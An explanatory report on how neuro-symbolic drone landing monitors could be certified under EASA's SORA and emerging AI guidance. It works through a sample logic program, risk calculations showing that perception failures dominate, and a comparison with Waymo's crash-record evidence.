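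| SAIL | Evidence about the design |
|---|---|
| I–III | The authority may accept the designer's own statement |
| IV | EASA issues a design verification report |
| V–VI | EASA issues a type certificate |

SORA rates a safety measure on integrity (how well it reduces the risk) and assurance (how certain it is that the measure works that well). The overall rating is the lower of the two, so an excellent flight monitor rates low if the only evidence for it is its designer's claim, as does a thoroughly checked logic program that depends on a poor detector.

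SORA also defines "in control" more strictly than most engineers would. An operation is in control only while the remote crew can manage the situation without putting people in immediate danger. If a drone descends as commanded onto someone its camera missed, that is arguably a loss of control, even though every motor works. SORA does not yet cover collisions between two drones. EASA expects operators who fly many drones at once to have their own method of keeping them apart, and a written separation rule like the one in the New York test could be part of that method.

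### Rules for neural networks are still proposals

None of the ten steps deals specifically with neural networks. EASA is preparing separate requirements for them, but these were not yet law in the autumn of 2026.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2019/947 | Binding law | Drone categories and authorisations |
| SORA 2.5 | Accepted method, though operators may propose another | Risk assessment in the specific category |
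| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 (2024) | Guidance | Machine learning that assists or works with people |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | Proposal | General requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation |
| EASA Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 (2026) | Draft guidance | Adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and advanced automation |

Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments on EASA's 2025 proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal, which will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation, was planned for 2026 (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*) but had not appeared by September.

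The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, which EASA calls Levels 1 and 2. A monitor that warns a remote pilot would be Level 1, and one that diverts the drone itself under a pilot's supervision would be Level 2. If nobody can intervene in time, the monitor is Level 3, which only the draft concept paper explores. EASA (2026) announced when it opened the consultation that the draft also covers symbolic AI, so any part of a system written as logic may still fall under the AI guidance.

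A national authority can already ask about a drone's neural network, because existing safety objectives apply to any technology. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking what the system should not be used for, how the developers selected and labeled the data, whether the testing covers abnormal conditions, and how the operator will notice if performance gets worse after deployment. Written rules help answer the first question but hardly help with the other three.

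The first AI systems that EASA certifies will probably be simpler than a landing monitor. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named runway-overrun alerts as the likely first application, followed by traffic detection.

### Road vehicles and the EU AI Act

Road vehicles have two relevant standards, neither of which requires readable rules. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them mandatory. UL 4600 requires the developer of an autonomous vehicle to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists hazards and topics the argument must address but sets no maximum crash rate. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI components, including their data, training and monitoring in use.

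The EU AI Act is binding, but its timetable has changed. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Council gave final approval to a package of simplifications in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Authorities began enforcing the Act and its transparency rules on 2 August (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026), and further rules took effect on 2 December (THEMIS 5.0, *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again*, 2026).

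These dates matter less for drones because the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly to drone design. Under Article 108, the EU has to take those requirements into account when it writes aviation safety rules, and EASA presents its 2025 proposal as the response. The Act treats type-approved road vehicles in a similar way.

### A safety case for a landing monitor

Take a drone that delivers parcels to gardens. Say its authorisation lets it start descending from 30 m only if no uninvolved person is within 15 m of the landing point, and the monitor keeps checking on the way down. A short program could express this:

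```
hold :- person(X), near_pad(X), \+ involved(X).
hold :- \+ view_clear.
descend :- \+ hold.
```

The second line makes the drone wait unless the software has positively established that nothing blocks the drone's view. The program protects people only if the engineer understood the legal condition, the rules express it, perception supplies true facts, the software computes the right answer in time, and the aircraft acts on it.

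According to EASA's guidance, people are involved only if they know the risk and have explicitly agreed to take part. A customer can agree in an app, but if two people are standing in the garden, the detector can't tell which of them agreed. The safest solution is to delete `involved` from the program and ask the customer to stay indoors. A lawyer who knows nothing about image recognition could find this problem by reading one line of the program, which would be impossible with a network trained to output "descend" or "hold". Like the ProMis flight rules, the program lacks a set of test scenes with answers from someone who knows the law.

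The easiest part to establish is whether the rules express the condition. With one person in the scene, the program has four basic facts, which give 16 combinations. Seven of these permit descent, and an inspector can read all seven. In one, a person is near the landing point but involved, which is the exception the inspector should question. But errors in readable rules still get published, such as the gap in the ProMis weight limit. Nobody has measured how often reviewers of such programs catch mistakes.

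If a language model drafts the rules, authorities may have to approve the model, as they sometimes do with tools that engineers use. EASA's paper for Asia-Pacific authorities proposes that a tool may not need separate approval if people fully and independently verify its output. This favours written rules, since people can verify a page of logic but not the parameters of a network. The experts who corrected NeuroSymLand's rules mostly judged results and summaries, which probably falls short of full verification.

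An engineer can check this program's compiled circuit against the complete list of 16 worlds. ProbLog, Scallop and Clingo are general research tools, and showing that they meet the standards for airborne software would take a lot of work. It may be easier to use them only on the ground, where the engineer would compile the program and check the circuit, then install the circuit on the drone without the tools. A fixed circuit also has a predictable running time, but the drone must also run the network and the code that turns images into facts, which took most of the running time in NeuroSymLand.

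Readable rules help least with the last step, from command to aircraft. Suppose a picture can be a second old before processing starts, processing takes another second, and the drone needs one more second to stop. With a 60° field of view, a downward camera at 10 m sees the ground out to about 6 m from the landing point. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 4 m in three seconds, so the drone can stop in time. A cyclist at 6 metres per second covers 18 m and is under the drone before it stops. Only flight tests can establish the stopping time, though the log would record whether the monitor ordered a hold that the drone failed to carry out.

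### How missed people dominate the risk

Perception comes third in this chain, and it can easily account for nearly all of the risk. Assume that the drone makes four deliveries per flight hour, that an uninvolved person is underneath in one delivery out of 1,000, and that continuing the descent would be fatal in one of 100 such cases. Without a monitor, the expected number of deaths per flight hour would be

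$$4 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 4 \times 10^{-5}$$

which is 40 times SORA's ground-risk target. Multiplying this by the chance that each part of the monitor fails when it is needed gives the remaining risk. The failure rates below are invented, but the one for perception is not especially pessimistic.

| Cause of failure | Chance per encounter | Deaths per million flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Perception misses the person | 0.05 | 2.0 |
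| Rules give the wrong answer | 0.0001 | 0.004 |
| Software fails or is late | 0.00001 | 0.0004 |
| Aircraft doesn't obey | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Total | about 0.051 | about 2.04 |

The total risk is twice the target, and perception accounts for 98 percent of it. Proving the rules perfect would reduce the risk by 0.2 percent, while halving the miss rate would reduce it by 49 percent. Adding a radar that misses one person in ten, independently of the camera, would reduce the total to about 0.24 deaths per million hours. That independence would need its own evidence, as it would for two cameras in glare.

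SORA converts the target into a SAIL and a list of objectives, and doesn't require the operator to calculate such a total. But the calculation shows where testing would be most useful and makes that testing feasible. To demonstrate fewer than one death per million hours directly, with 95 percent confidence, a fleet would have to fly about 3 million hours without a death. If perception may account for a quarter of the target rate, its miss rate has to be below 0.6 percent, and about 480 independent encounters without a miss would demonstrate that. The operator can stage those encounters with volunteers and a drone hovering at a safe distance. The encounters have to include dusk, rain, umbrellas and children. A thousand video frames of one volunteer count as roughly one encounter.

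The assumptions about how often people are underneath and how often a collision is fatal need evidence too. If people are underneath in one delivery out of 100, the total risk is ten times as high.

### The case for readable rules

The test team can use a program's named symbols to determine what to measure. This drone's safety depends on detecting people within 15 m of the landing point from a height of 30 m, so the trials have to cover that. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, identifies this kind of traceability as a gap in EASA's framework, which gives limited guidance on translating assumptions about an operation into evidence about a network. In a rule-based monitor, the symbols are a natural place to make that connection. A network that goes straight from image to action may detect people internally,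 but nobody has specified where or how well it must do so.

Engineers can also change rules without retraining. If the authority increases the required distance from 15 m to 30 m, an engineer edits one number and reruns the logic tests the same day. An end-to-end network would need new training data, and its behaviour in unrelated scenes might change.

The detector still needs new evidence. From 30 m, the example camera covers the ground out to about 17 m, so most of the enlarged zone is outside the picture. The program would find nobody there and let the drone descend. The drone would have to check from 52 m, where people look smaller and the detector probably misses more of them. If the engineer had defined `view_clear` to require the whole zone in view, the drone would not descend until someone solved this problem, which is a good reason to write the rule that way.

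The third advantage is replay. An investigator who has the recorded facts and the program version can recompute a decision exactly, then change one fact and see whether the decision changes. For example, if a drone descended beside a person and the log contains `person` but not `near_pad`, the position estimate was wrong; if the log contains neither, the detector failed. An investigator can also rerun an end-to-end network from the stored image and parameters, but its internal values don't separate detection errors from position errors as clearly. With either system, the investigator needs the image to find what the detector missed.

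Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers black-box systems unsuitable for such uses in aviation. People can't understand or track the inputs, processing and decisions of these systems.

*Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) brings symbols into perception itself. Hallyburton and Pajic point out that many accurate perception models only match patterns and come with limited security guarantees. Their framework detects objects and the relations between them together, so that the robot can check whether a scene makes sense. For example, a detector that reports a boat in the middle of a car park has probably made a mistake or come under attack. This addresses the part of the safety case that matters most, which rules applied after perception can't do. The evidence comes from simulators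 and recorded datasets. Consistency checks also work better against objects that shouldn't be there than against missing ones, because a garden still looks normal when the detector has missed the person in it.

The US defence research agency DARPA announced a larger effort with the same aim in 2022. Its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme (ANSR) was set up to develop systems that combine learning with symbolic reasoning and come with evidence for assessing their safety and risk. The planned demonstration was an autonomous reconnaissance mission in a dense city. Producing the evidence along with the system is sensible, because a safety case is much harder to assemble for a finished system whose developers never recorded their assumptions.

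### What "certifiable" and "interpretable" have meant so far

NeuroSymLand's developers toned down their claims about certification between versions of their paper. In the first version of *Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning*, Qian, Deng and colleagues (2025) wrote that safety engineers could "formally verify" whether a landing site satisfies explicit preconditions, and they called the system a step toward "certifiable AI-driven safety". In the expanded version, they wrote that engineers can "inspect" which constraints a site violates. They described formal verification of the site selection as ongoing work, and their conclusion describes the system as interpretable and testable but no longer as certifiable.

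The later wording is more accurate. Checking one proof confirms that a conclusion follows from the facts in one scene. Verifying site selection would require showing that the program never picks a site with a listed hazard, whatever facts it receives. That is achievable for a short program, but the result would still depend on the network's labels. The expanded version also covers only the assessment of landing sites, not the landing itself.

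Without a user study, the claim that rule traces make decisions transparent to people remains untested. The claim is plausible for an engineer who has an afternoon to investigate one decision, but less obviously true for a remote pilot who has five seconds and is supervising several drones. EASA warns in its paper for Asia-Pacific authorities that operators may trust AI systems too much or too little, and a tidy list of reasons could encourage too much trust when one of them is based on a false detection.

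Researchers could run a useful study at low cost by planting errors in the rules of some landing programs and in the detections of others, then asking engineers and pilots to find them with and without traces. The important results would be how many errors each group found, how long it took, and how often people approved a bad site because the explanation looked convincing. If traces helped people find wrong rules but not wrong detections, they would help with only the smaller part of the risk.

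### Counting crashes instead

The robotaxi company Waymo can offer safety evidence that does not depend on readable rules. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

This record counts any failure that leads to an injury, including missed pedestrians, bad rules, late software and weak brakes, even if no engineer anticipated it. No robot that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic has a comparable record. The first version of the NeuroSymLand paper dismissed black-box testing because it provides only overall performance figures and no guarantees about particular properties. That description is fair, but at the scale of this record, an overall figure is better evidence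 of real safety than any proof in this field so far.

A crash record is much weaker evidence about rare events. An event that happens on average once every 500 million miles has a 58 percent chance of not occurring in 270 million miles. The record also covers only the software and roads used so far, so after a major update or a move to a new kind of road, the company has to argue that the earlier miles are still relevant.

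Injury figures can also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. By Waymo's account, nobody was hurt and no car hit anything, so the incident wouldn't change the injury figures.

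A monitor enforcing a one-line rule against driving into a closure might have stopped the cars, but only with a reliable `closed_road` fact, derived from cones, signs, parked police cars or an official data feed. If perception or the map caused the error, the rule would have failed too. Readable rules would more reliably have provided a quick diagnosis, by showing whether the car failed to recognise the closure or recognised it and drove in anyway. Regulators need to know which before they can judge a proposed repair.

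New drone operators can't rely on a crash record. After 10,000 flight hours without a death, the statistics alone rule out only fatality rates above about 300 per million hours, which is 300 times SORA's target. Operators therefore have to begin with a safety case and use their flights to check its assumptions. If one delivery in 1,000 involves an encounter with an uninvolved person, as assumed, a fleet making 10,000 deliveries a day would have about ten encounters a day and 480 in seven weeks. The monitor's log alone can't provide the miss rate, because it doesn't include the people the monitor missed. Someone would have to review images of the landings the monitor cleared, or put a second camera on the ground.
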